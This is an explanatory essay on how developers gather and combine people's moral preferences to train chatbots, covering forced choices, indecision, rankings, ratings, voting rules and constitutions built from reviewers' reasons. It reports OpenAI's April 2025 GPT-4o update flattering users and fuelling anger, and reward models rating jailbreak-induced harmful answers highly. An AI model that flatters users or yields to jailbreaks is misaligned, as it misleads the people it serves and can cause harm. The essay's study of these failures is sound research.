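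Reliability varies greatly from person to person, which the average does not show. Keswani and colleagues grouped participants by the stability of their answers and of the models trained on those answers. The 147 who were relatively stable on both increasingly relied on the feature they considered most important. Another 153 were unstable on both, and the importance they gave to different features kept shifting. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. For the unstable group, models trained on a single session also tended to make more errors as the number of questions since training increased.

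Participants' growing reliance on one feature has at least two possible explanations. They may have grown tired and stopped reading the other features, in which case their early answers are the better guide. Or they may have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later answers better. Some training methods give more weight to recent choices, which helps if people are learning but does harm if they are tired. Other methods treat unusual answers as noise, and could discard the first signs of a change of mind. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers can't tell why someone changed from choices alone, even over many sessions, and need people's reasons as well.

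In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States about the same kind of kidney decision. Four changed an opinion they had expressed earlier in the interview. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some participants said that more information about the patients might change their decision. The four changed their opinions because they had thought about the cases, so averaging their earlier and later answers would discard the result of that thinking.

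The interviews also revealed ways of reasoning that can look like errors when a simple model is fitted to the answers, even if the person applies them perfectly. Such models often assume that each unit of a feature adds the same amount to a patient's score, so that a fifth drink counts as much as a second. But half of the participants used cut-offs or other rules that don't work this way. Someone might ignore drinking up to a certain level and count it heavily beyond that. Others dropped features to make the decision manageable, or gave each patient a point for every advantage.

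A developer could separate some of the noise from reflection by asking a question twice in one session and again a week later. If answers given minutes apart differ, noise is the more likely cause, and averaging them is reasonable. If someone is consistent within each session but changes between them, the developer could show her both answers and ask which one she stands by. She might still pick the later answer only because it is fresh in her mind, but she would know she was choosing between them.

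### Conflict and indifference

People may hesitate over a close question because little depends on it, or because a great deal does. Flanigan and Si, whose proof about fairness across many decisions concerned what comparisons leave out, also provide a way to distinguish these two states. In their model, each of a person's weighted priorities pulls towards one of the options. The model adds up the evidence for each option separately, then calculates two quantities:

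total strength = evidence for X + evidence for Y

net direction = evidence for X − evidence for Y

In the diagnosis case, a reviewer might give a weight of 0.5 each to the father's right to know and to sparing him distress. If the choice is between telling the father and keeping quiet, his right to know might support telling him with a strength of 0.8, and sparing him distress might support silence with the same strength. The evidence for each option is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the choice is instead between two almost identical ways of telling him, each priority might support a different option with a strength of only 0.02, so the evidence for each is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01.

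| Pulls towards X and Y | Evidence for X | Evidence for Y | Total strength | Net direction | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | Conflict |
| 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | Indifference |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Prefers X |

Two thresholds determine a person's state. In some of Flanigan and Si's simulations, both are 0.25. A person is then indifferent if the total strength is below 0.25. If the total strength is higher, the person is in conflict when the net direction, whichever option it favours, is less than a quarter of the total strength.

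The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the net direction, which is 0 for both conflict and indifference, so it predicts an even split in either case. A developer who sees that split would conclude that either response will do. This is correct for the indifferent reviewer, but the conflicted reviewer thinks something important is lost whichever response the chatbot gives. He might want the chatbot to acknowledge the loss or look for an alternative.

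One participant in the kidney interviews described this kind of conflict. Asked to choose between a patient who would live 10 more years and had a dependent and a patient who would live 20 more years and had none, the participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si found at least one sign of indecision in 18 of the 20 transcripts. These signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common in ordinary speech, so the count probably overstates how many people were torn.

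### What forced answers cost

Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate the damage when undecided people have to choose. A program tried to learn from forced choices how a simulated person weighed five features, so that it could pick one of five candidates for a scarce good. It assumed that every answer followed the Bradley-Terry formula, but the simulated people departed from the formula when they were conflicted or indifferent.

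| What the person did when undecided | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important feature that settled the matter | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is a share of the typical difference in value between the best and worst candidate, and the worst-case loss is a share of the largest possible difference. Most decisions therefore turned out well, but a few could go badly wrong. The program's estimates of the weights were off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. A developer who only wanted good decisions on average might accept these errors, but they would mislead one who wanted to know what people value.

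Letting people report indecision avoids forcing these answers, and it also made learning faster in the simulations. At a moderate level of indecision, a program that used such reports needed about 25 questions to bring its error in the weights below 0.05, on a scale with a maximum of 2. With forced answers that followed the formula perfectly, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions. It was 0.34 if the program instead discarded the questions people couldn't decide. Separate answers for conflict and indifference hardly improved on a single "can't decide" option, so the distinction is more useful for interpreting answers than for learning the weights.

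Reports of indecision can reveal more about a person's priorities than forced choices do. Suppose two priorities with unknown weights, w and 1 − w, each pull with strength 0.8 in opposite directions. If a person is forced to choose and picks the first option without error, we learn only that w is between 0.5 and 1. If the person can report conflict and does, the two sides nearly balance, and the thresholds above put w between 0.375 and 0.625, a range half as wide.

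These savings depend on favourable conditions, so real people may need more than 25 questions. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise, the program knew in advance which features could matter, and it chose each question to be as informative as possible. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that the benefit of choosing questions this way depends on whether the program's assumptions are right and how much people's answers vary. Even in the simulations, the perfect forced answers worked better when indecision was extremely common.

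### Should people be allowed not to choose?

A defender of forced questions can reply that real decisions are forced too. Somebody has to get the kidney, and a chatbot has to write something to the daughter. If survey respondents refuse to choose, the developer or the machine will choose for them. Boerstler and colleagues add that patients care about the outcome even when the person deciding is indifferent.

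This is a good reason to find out which way undecided people lean, as the 71 to 29 split suggests many do, but a weaker reason to hide their indecision. A hospital that must allocate a kidney can still hold a lottery between two patients, and a car can be designed to ignore its victims' age. The designers need to know whether people would prefer such a rule, and they can't learn this from forced choices between two patients or two victims.

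People may also use the option to avoid hard thinking. Flanigan and Si acknowledge this risk, and McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people often flip coins to escape a difficult decision, and perhaps responsibility for it. Participants in the kidney experiments still picked a patient in about 70% of their answers when a coin was available, but nobody knows how many of the coin flips were evasions. If a reviewer clicks "can't decide" because he wants to finish, a program that treats this as his real judgment will infer that he gives the father's right to know and the father's peace of mind nearly equal weight.

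A developer could first let people answer "can't decide", then ask those who do which option they would choose if they had to. This would record both their indecision and which option they lean towards, and people could no longer use "can't decide" to avoid choosing. The second question takes extra time, but only in the cases where a single forced answer is most likely to mislead.

### When people can leave the two options

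Sometimes people can't decide because they would reject both options if they could. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, studied this with 307 dilemmas, about half from film plots and the rest based on situations an AI system might face. Each dilemma started with two options, and they added two more. One was a compromise that kept an important aim from each side. The other reframed the problem, for example by introducing a new principle or a person the original options overlooked.

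Graduates and graduate students wrote the added options for 164 of the dilemmas, and OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Five participants then judged each dilemma with all four options shown. When people had written the additions, the compromise won 34.8% of the time and the reframed option 25.6%, or about 60% together. The two would win half the time by chance, so the preference for them was not overwhelming. But a survey with only the original options would have recorded one of those every time, including the roughly 60% of cases where people preferred an added option.

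The judges rarely chose either kind of alternative when the film dilemmas concerned safety and security, which Choi and colleagues interpret as a preference for decisive action when someone is in danger. A choice between two options may therefore work well for some moral questions.

The study doesn't show what people would suggest unprompted, because the writers were told to write one compromise and one reframing, each in about 25 words or fewer. But other evidence suggests that many people favor compromise. In an experiment by Guzmán and colleagues, cited by Choi and colleagues, 1,745 people judged dilemmas about war, and 71% chose an intermediate option at least once when such options were available.

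In the diagnosis case, Response C reframes the daughter's request by asking what her father would want. A reviewer who sees only the cover story and the refusal cannot choose it. The developer could ask reviewers to write such alternatives, but this takes much more effort than clicking. A language model can write them easily, and in Choi and colleagues' comparisons, evaluators generally preferred the models' alternatives to those written by people, although better-constructed alternatives tended to be less practical.

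Using language models as the judges too would be riskier. People chose the added options 60% of the time when humans had written them and 62% of the time when GPT-5 had. For fifteen language models, the figures were 41% and 82%. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of this gap. Until someone tests both kinds of option on the same dilemmas, a developer who lets models write the alternatives has good reason to let people choose among them.

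## Do rankings, ratings or approvals say more than pairs?

A reviewer who reads all three responses to the daughter can rank them, rate each one, or mark the ones he would accept. These formats record information that a pairwise comparison leaves out, but they have their own weaknesses. The choice of format also limits how a developer can combine the answers of people who disagree.

### Rankings as repeated choices

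The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices. The reviewer picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on until none remain. As in the Bradley-Terry formula, a response's chance of being picked is its strength divided by the combined strength of all the responses still available.

Suppose three responses to some other prompt, A, B and C, have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. A comes first with probability 4/7. B then has two of the remaining three units of strength, so it comes second with probability 2/3, and C is last by default:

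P(A, B, C) = 4/7 × 2/3 ≈ 0.38

The reverse order has a probability of 1/7 × 2/6, or about 0.05. With two responses, the ranking takes a single pick, and the model becomes the Bradley-Terry formula.

A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise results, but they are not independent. If the reviewer misreads one response and puts it last, three of the six may be wrong for the same reason. Six reviewers who each compared one pair would provide stronger evidence, because their mistakes would be unrelated. Treating the pairs as independent also gives weight to results that a ranking cannot produce. For three responses A, B and C with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, it implies an 18% chance of a circular result, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

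For the same reason, a ranking can hide a reviewer's uncertainty. If he contradicts himself when comparing responses in separate pairs, the developer can see that he finds the case hard. His ranking of the same responses will always look consistent.

Best-worst choice is a quicker form of ranking, in which the reviewer marks only the best and worst responses in a set. With four responses, the best beats the other three and the worst also loses to the middle two, so two clicks settle five of the six pairs. With ten responses, they settle only 17 of 45. That may be enough if the developer mainly wants to know which responses to encourage and which to prevent.

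Neither format records how far apart the responses are. The ranking C, B, A could come from a reviewer who finds the refusal nearly as good as Response C, or from one who finds both the refusal and the cover story disgraceful.

### What the strength of a preference adds

Scores would distinguish between those two reviewers. The strength of a preference matters most when a few people have much more at stake than everyone else. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students.

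Suppose the information is a slight nuisance to 80% of users, who each lose 1 point of benefit, while the other 20% each gain 20 points because they learn how they can afford college. Including it raises the average benefit by 3.2 points (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1). In a comparison, however, 80% of users vote against it, and the split would be the same if the low-income students gained only 1 point. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, however many the developer collects. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) finds that this problem occurs even with one prompt and two responses, unless the probability that a user chooses a response rises linearly with how much more it benefits them than the other.

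A model fitted to honest scores on a common scale would recover the average. But people use scales differently. One reviewer might give Responses C, B and A scores of 8, 4 and 3, while another gives them 5, 1 and 0. If the developer subtracts each reviewer's average, both sets become +3, −1 and −2. This correction is right if the second reviewer is simply a harsh marker, but it removes part of her moral judgement if she thinks all three responses are bad.

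### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Scores and comparisons can also favour different responses. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score chatbot responses from 1 to 7 based on accuracy, coherence, harmlessness and their own judgement. They separately collected comparisons of the same responses, allowing "equal" as an answer, and checked whether the response with the higher score also won the comparison.

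| Result for 500 pairs of responses | Share |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same response | 27.3% |
| Both formats produced a tie | 13.3% |
| Only the scores were tied | 27.5% |
| Only the comparison was a tie | 17.5% |
| The formats favoured opposite responses | 14.2% |

The two formats gave different results about 59% of the time. Most of these differences involved a tie in one format, which is unsurprising because people used a seven-point scale and gave many top scores. But when there was a winner in both formats, the winners differed about a third of the time. If the formats had been unrelated, the same numbers of wins and ties would have led to agreement in about 33% of cases, not far below the actual 41%.

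Ordinary disagreement between people probably explains part of this. One person's comparison matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. The format also seems to matter. In one example, people comparing two responses preferred the denser one because the other seemed dull, while people scoring the responses separately penalised the denser one for not following the instructions.

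The feedback format can also bias tests of the finished system. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by an OpenAI model, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. People then judged the selected responses against those of a reference model. When the judges compared responses, the reward model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When they scored responses instead, the improvements were about 4 and 5 points. A developer who uses the same format for training and testing may therefore overestimate how much that format helped.

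Survey researchers have had a similar dispute about values for decades. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) used a 1980 American survey to compare rankings and ratings of the qualities people consider desirable in children. The two methods put the qualities in a similar order for the whole sample, but they led to different conclusions about how one person's values relate to one another.

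Rankings force people to make trade-offs. A parent who moves obedience up the list has to move something else down, so obedience and curiosity can look opposed even if she prizes both. Ratings let her call both very important, but many people rate nearly everything as important, which reveals little about what they would give up. *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1988) examined why the correlations between values differ between rankings and ratings. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) argued that ratings were the more valid measure. One compromise is to have people pick the most and least important values before they rate them all. In tests, this spread the ratings out more than rating alone did.

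### Using both formats

A developer can use both ratings and comparisons. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, note that most published studies favour comparisons, but ratings are quicker to give and far more abundant. Their method learns from both by treating each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. A high rating means the real item beat the imaginary one, and the program estimates how good the imaginary item is.

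They tested the method on simulated ratings and comparisons of 100 items. Mixing the formats had no advantage when all items mattered equally and the program chose pairs at random. It helped greatly when the best items mattered most and the program used ratings to decide which promising items to compare. In one such test, a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating. With the largest budget, the correlation between estimated and true scores, weighted towards the best items, was about 0.6 with either format alone and over 0.9 with a mixture. Any split worked about equally well as long as each format received at least 10% of the budget.

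Chatbot training resembles this situation because reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the highest-scoring responses. But the simulation generated both kinds of feedback from the same underlying scores, whereas the people in the study by Bansal and colleagues may have applied different standards in the two formats. If they did, combining their answers would mix two opinions instead of giving a more precise estimate of one.

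Two other papers from 2026 found relative judgements more useful than absolute scores, but their judges were language models, not people. In *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), several models scored 10,000 texts for each value, from −10 to 10, on how strongly they supported or opposed it. Models also ranked the texts, and the researchers used Plackett-Luce to turn the rankings into scores.

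| Measure | Direct scores | Scores from rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance between models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Texts on which models disagreed about support or opposition | 48% | 29% |
| Agreement with human labels on the order of two texts | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Some of this stability may come from averaging, since each ranking-based score combines several judgements. Kim and colleagues built their final dataset mostly from rankings of just two texts, because these best balanced reliability and cost.

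Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, altered a model's internal activity so that its answers on climate policy emphasised particular values. They measured the effect with pairwise judgements because absolute scores were too coarse to detect it. With absolute scores, the R² (the share of variation that a statistical model explains) was below 0.03. Both papers are useful to developers who use models as judges, but neither tested whether people have the same difficulty with scores.

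### Approvals and the flattering chatbot

An approval is simpler than a score, since the reviewer only decides whether a response is good enough. Unlike a forced comparison or a ranking, it lets him reject every response. If the developer shows him only the cover story and the refusal, he can give both a thumbs-down. However, approvals don't rank the accepted responses, and people differ in what they consider good enough.

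Thumbs buttons in a chatbot are easy to use, and developers can immediately turn the clicks into a reward. But the clicks may reveal little about people's values, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows. OpenAI partly blamed the update's flattery on a new reward based on thumbs data. In May it wrote that the update had also fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions, and that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

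A user who is furious with her brother may sincerely like an answer that takes her side. Her thumbs-up accurately records that preference, but she may also value fairness to her family and regret the message she sends him an hour later. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. To measure that, the company would need to learn what users think after they have acted on an answer, which an immediate thumbs-up cannot record.

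More informative feedback was available before the release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, published by DeepLearning.AI, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", although nobody had told them to look for flattery. But the update had done well in A/B tests, in which some users receive a new version and others keep the old one, so OpenAI released it. The A/B results came from ordinary users and were easier to measure than the testers' vague impression.

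The problem is partly the question people are answering when they press the buttons. A thumbs-up in a chat window can mean that the answer was correct, kind or merely welcome. If a reviewer who wasn't involved in the quarrel used the same two buttons to answer "Should a chatbot say this to her?", their approval would be much better evidence of a moral judgement.

### How the format limits the voting rule

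A developer also has to combine the answers of people who disagree, and some methods require more than pairwise comparisons. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options. Suppose the options are the responses to the daughter: the cover story (A), the refusal (B) and the question about her father's wishes (C).

| Number of reviewers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
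| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C receives 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so the chatbot should ask about the father's wishes.

Instant runoff eliminates the response with the fewest first places, which is C with six. Four of C's supporters then count towards A and two towards B, so A wins by 12 to 11, and the chatbot should write the cover story.

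The ranked pairs rule starts from head-to-head results. Here, 12 reviewers prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A, so the majorities form a circle. The rule drops the narrowest majority, A over B, which leaves the order B, C, A. B ranks first, so under this rule the chatbot should refuse.

The three rules use the same opinions but need different data. A developer can calculate the Borda count from head-to-head totals alone, since a response's points equal the votes it wins against the others. C wins 15 votes against A and 10 against B, so it gets 25 points. Ranked pairs also needs only these totals, but instant runoff needs whole rankings.

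Suppose two of the reviewers who ranked A, C, B change to C, A, B, while two who ranked B, C, A change to B, A, C. Two people have moved C above A and two have moved A above C, so every head-to-head total stays the same. But A now has six first places, B has nine and C has eight. Instant runoff eliminates A, and B beats C by 13 to 10. The winner changes from the cover story to the refusal, but a developer with only the pairwise totals would see no difference.

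Developers can't work out approval counts or average scores from rankings, because rankings don't show which responses a person accepts or how much better one is than another. Scores are more flexible, since developers can turn them into a ranking, apart from ties, and then into pairs. But the study by Bansal and colleagues suggests that people might have given different answers if asked to compare the pairs directly.

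### What pooled comparisons add up to

A developer who pools everyone's comparisons and fits a single reward model has chosen a voting rule, perhaps without realising it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, which here means how often each response wins overall. Fitting stops when each response's predicted share of wins matches its actual share. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the response that wins most often gets the highest score.

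For the 23 reviewers, the fitted scores are about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A. The reward model therefore predicts that most people prefer the refusal to the cover story, but 12 of the 23 reviewers prefer the cover story.

The proof assumes that the developer has unlimited data, samples every pair equally often, and uses a reward model that can give each response any score. Other assumptions can lead to a different rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF does follow majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison.

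Borda count can reject a response that beats every other one head to head. In the earlier example of 100 reviewers, 63 preferred B to A and 70 preferred C to A. Suppose 51 also prefer B to C. B then beats both alternatives, but C has more wins in total, 119 to 114, so Borda count picks C. This may be reasonable if C is a compromise more people can accept, but the developer should decide deliberately whether to favor such compromises.

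A more serious fault is that adding a near-identical response can change the result. Suppose the developer adds B2, a reworded version of the refusal, and 12 of the 23 reviewers prefer the original wording while 11 prefer the new one. Nobody's opinion of the cover story or the question has changed, but B gains 12 wins over B2 and finishes with 36, ahead of C with 35.

Conitzer and colleagues warn that chatbot responses may often be this similar. The ranked pairs voting method is designed to avoid this problem and uses the same pairwise totals, so a developer could switch to it without collecting new feedback.

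Pooling also hides differences in what reviewers were trying to judge. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, reviewers chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%.

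They then trained a reward model to estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. Judging responses by the low end of the range cut the combined rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method depends on assumptions about how opinions vary, because the pooled comparisons don't show which answers came from the same person.

### How many answers each person gives

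Those links between answers can matter more than the number of comparisons. For example, one group of users might be evenly split over whether chatbots should be candid or discreet about illness, while nobody in it cares about length. A second group might all be indifferent to candour, but half want short answers and half want long ones.

Suppose a developer asks some people to choose between a short candid answer and a long discreet one, and asks others to choose between a long candid answer and a short discreet one. Each question would split people evenly if half preferred candour and half discretion, but also if half preferred long answers and half short ones. The developer can tell these cases apart by asking each person both questions. People who disagree about candour will choose the candid answer twice or the discreet answer twice, while people who disagree about length will choose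 one candid answer and one discreet one.

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. They assume that a response has a list of features and that each person gives every feature a weight. If each person makes one comparison, a developer with enough people and enough different questions can find the response with the highest average value, but can't find out how widely opinions are spread around that average.

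The spread matters to anyone who wants to avoid a response that some people hate. Ge and colleagues use a measure that subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

adjusted value = average − α × standard deviation

The number α sets how much disagreement lowers a response's score. Suppose half of the users value one response at 10 and half value it at 3, so its average is 6.5 and its standard deviation is 3.5. Another response that everyone values at 6 has a lower average but no spread. With α at 0.5, the first response scores 6.5 − 0.5 × 3.5 = 4.75 and the second scores 6, so the second ranks higher.

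Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of opinions. A single comparison is also enough if it records whether the preference is strong. Developers often discard the record of which answers came from the same person by storing them without a reviewer identifier. An anonymous code for each reviewer would preserve it without making the question harder.

The result on averages doesn't contradict the proof that comparisons can't always recover average benefit, because Ge and colleagues make stronger assumptions. They assume that everyone has the same overall strength of feeling, so a person can care more about one feature only by caring less about others. They also assume that the developer can produce a pair of responses with any difference in features, which would be hard with moral considerations.

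### Exaggerated scores

Scores can directly show how strong a preference is, but people can exaggerate them. Conitzer and colleagues describe a reviewer who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6 each. If all three are honest, the average is 5. If she reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to the score she thinks is right. The median, or middle score, is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0, so exaggerating doesn't help her.

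People can use similar tactics with comparisons and rankings. Among the 23 reviewers, C beats B by one Borda point. If two of the nine who favour the refusal falsely claim to prefer the cover story to C, C drops to 23 points and B wins with 24. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that people who understand how a developer combines feedback could also influence the result by choosing which comparisons to provide.

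Paid reviewers who will never use the chatbot have little reason to do this. Members of the public who care how a chatbot answers questions about abortion or religion are more tempted, and they may be the people whose moral views a developer most wants to collect.

The median protects against exaggerated scores, but it ignores much of how strongly reviewers feel. If two reviewers give a response 6 and a third sincerely gives it 0 because she thinks it would do serious harm, the median is 6, the same as if she had only a mild complaint.

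## Can written reasons be turned into principles or scoring criteria?

Scores can show how strongly someone dislikes a response, but not why. If reviewers also write down their reasons, a developer can try to turn these into principles that apply to many prompts, or into a rubric, which lists criteria that a response to one particular prompt either meets or fails. People outside the company could read and object to the principles or the rubric, which they can't do with the weights of a reward model.

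### Guessing the reason from the choice

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) discusses a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one response, the chatbot apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, longer response, it names the two words it doesn't understand and asks for more context. The reviewer preferred the longer response.

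The reviewer's written explanation for this choice was about tone. The shorter response seemed a little snarky, and the request to use English seemed dismissive. Anyone who saw only the choice would probably conclude that the reviewer wanted more detail. A developer who turned that conclusion into the principle "give detailed answers" would get longer replies that could be just as rude.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for making such guesses on a large scale. It reverses constitutional training, which starts with principles, by starting with people's choices and searching for a short list of principles that would lead a model to make the same choices. A language model reads the pairs and proposes principles that might explain each choice. A program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The method then tests the remaining principles on the recorded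 choices and keeps those that predict them well.

Like a reward model, the method can't separate "be polite" from "be detailed" if the politer response is usually also the longer one. But a developer may well believe a wrong principle written in plain English, because it looks like an explanation in a way that a weight in a neural network does not.

### Starting from what people wrote

Bell and colleagues developed an alternative called Grounded Constitutional AI, which uses people's written reasons and their statements of general values. The reasons come from HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which reviewers explain their preferences between responses. The value statements come from PRISM's opening survey, where participants described how AI should behave.

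The general statements are included because people rarely comment on problems they don't encounter. If a chatbot never insults anyone, reviewers are unlikely to write that it should avoid insults. A keyword count supports this. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 explanations and 11.5% of the PRISM statements. For words related to safety, the figures were 2.5% and 10.7%.

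The method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each explanation or statement as one or more general principles. For example, one PRISM participant asked for a friendly AI that remembers past conversations, and the model split this into separate principles.
2. A program represents the meaning of each principle as a list of numbers and groups principles whose numbers are close. For the PRISM statements, it uses a grouping method that tries to keep less common values represented.
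3. The language model summarises the five principles nearest the centre of each group as a single principle.
4. The program scores the summaries and selects the best five from each source, which gives a constitution of ten.

For principles that come from explanations, the score depends on how well they predict people's choices:

score = correct predictions / (comparisons where the principle is relevant + 9)

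The extra 9 lowers the scores of principles that rarely apply. A principle relevant to six comparisons that predicts all of them scores 6/15 = 0.40, while one relevant to 300 that predicts 210 of them scores 210/309, or about 0.68. Principles from general statements aren't about particular responses, so the program ranks them by how tightly their groups cluster, as a rough sign of agreement.

This last step weakens the link to what people wrote, because it selects a principle that predicts more choices over an accurate account of an unusual reason, even if few reviewers had that principle in mind. A tight group shows that several people expressed similar ideas, but it doesn't show that anyone else would accept them. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody voted for the selected principles, and recommend that the people affected discuss and ratify them before a developer uses them.

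To evaluate the result, they also ran the inverse method on the HelpSteer2 choices and showed both constitutions to 51 people.

| Question | Preferred the grounded constitution | Preferred the inferred one | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which should govern AI for the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which is better grounded morally? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
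| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Which could a diverse community accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

The written reasons may not have caused these large margins. Half of the grounded principles came from PRISM's value statements, which the inverse method never received. The grounded constitution includes principles about avoiding false or harmful information and acting impartially, while the inferred one is mostly about clear paragraphs and detailed answers. When participants explained their preferences, all 70 answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded constitution. A fairer test of written reasons would leave out PRISM and compare principles from the HelpSteer2 explanations with principles from the choices alone.

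Another 50 people rated principles from both constitutions one at a time, and the ratings differed little. The largest gap, on fairness, favoured the inferred principles by 4.33 to 4.08 out of 5. Few people would object to a principle such as "Directly answers the user's specific request". The inferred constitution does badly because of what it omits, which people can't see when they read one principle at a time.

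Bell and colleagues then trained two copies of Mistral-7B, a small language model, one on each constitution. The choice of constitution barely affected scores on standard tests. On MMLU, which covers general knowledge and reasoning, the grounded model scored 62.4% and the other 62.1%. On a test of social bias, they scored 42.3% and 42.7%. The difference was much larger on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, where the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the grounded model's answers and 37% of the other model's. The researchers labelled these answers themselves, so these figures are less reliable than the test scores.

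### When principles conflict

Even accurate principles don't determine a decision when they conflict. Suppose a constitution has three principles: be honest towards everyone affected, be gentle, and do what the user asks. In the diagnosis case, honesty favours the refusal, while the other two favour the cover story. The cover story wins two to one if the principles count equally, but the refusal wins if honesty takes priority.

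In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much the way principles are applied matters for the inverse method, which two of them had helped develop. They used three collections of human choices and six language models. When a language model was given the whole constitution with no set rule for applying it, it reproduced 64.5% of people's choices. A simple majority vote among the principles reproduced 60.7%. Although both procedures used the same principles, they agreed with each other in only 73.4% of comparisons.

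Models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time. When the same model applied a principle twice, it gave the same answer about 81% of the time. Some of the disagreement between models is therefore random, and the rest comes from how they interpret the words.

A language model can also fill gaps in a constitution with its own preferences. If the list doesn't mention deceit, a model that tends to reject deceit may still reject the cover story, and the developer will credit the list with a correct prediction. Clifford and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the language model's lead over majority voting. They tried to improve the principles by discarding weak ones early and rewriting mediocre ones using examples where they had failed. Majority voting then reproduced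 64.6% of the choices and the language model 65.5%, and the two agreed in 78.4% of comparisons, more often than before. Rewriting hardly reduced disagreement between models about individual principles.

Their principles were guesses based on choices, so the experiment doesn't show how well principles drawn from written reasons would do. Better sources for the principles wouldn't be enough to settle which principle takes priority. If the verdict on a prompt changes with the model or the voting rule, a developer could ask reviewers how they would weigh the principles in that case.

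### Asking the public for criteria

A criterion written for one prompt leaves less room for interpretation than a general principle. For example, two models' ratings may differ on whether Response C respects the father's autonomy, but their ratings should match more often on whether it includes a question about what he would want to know.

OpenAI collected criteria of this kind in its public-input study of August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed 5 to 20 invented prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. For every prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their choices. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10, using positive numbers for things a response should do, negative numbers for things it should avoid, and numbers further from zero for things they cared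 about more. They could also write and rate their own criteria.

The company first used the study to check its Model Spec. It had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same four responses according to the Spec, and participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate how well the Spec itself matches public opinion, because GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from human preference data and could agree with participants even where the Spec gave little guidance.

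OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed new wording, and tested whether the wording brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the feedback and wrote proposals. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read every explanation in a much larger survey.

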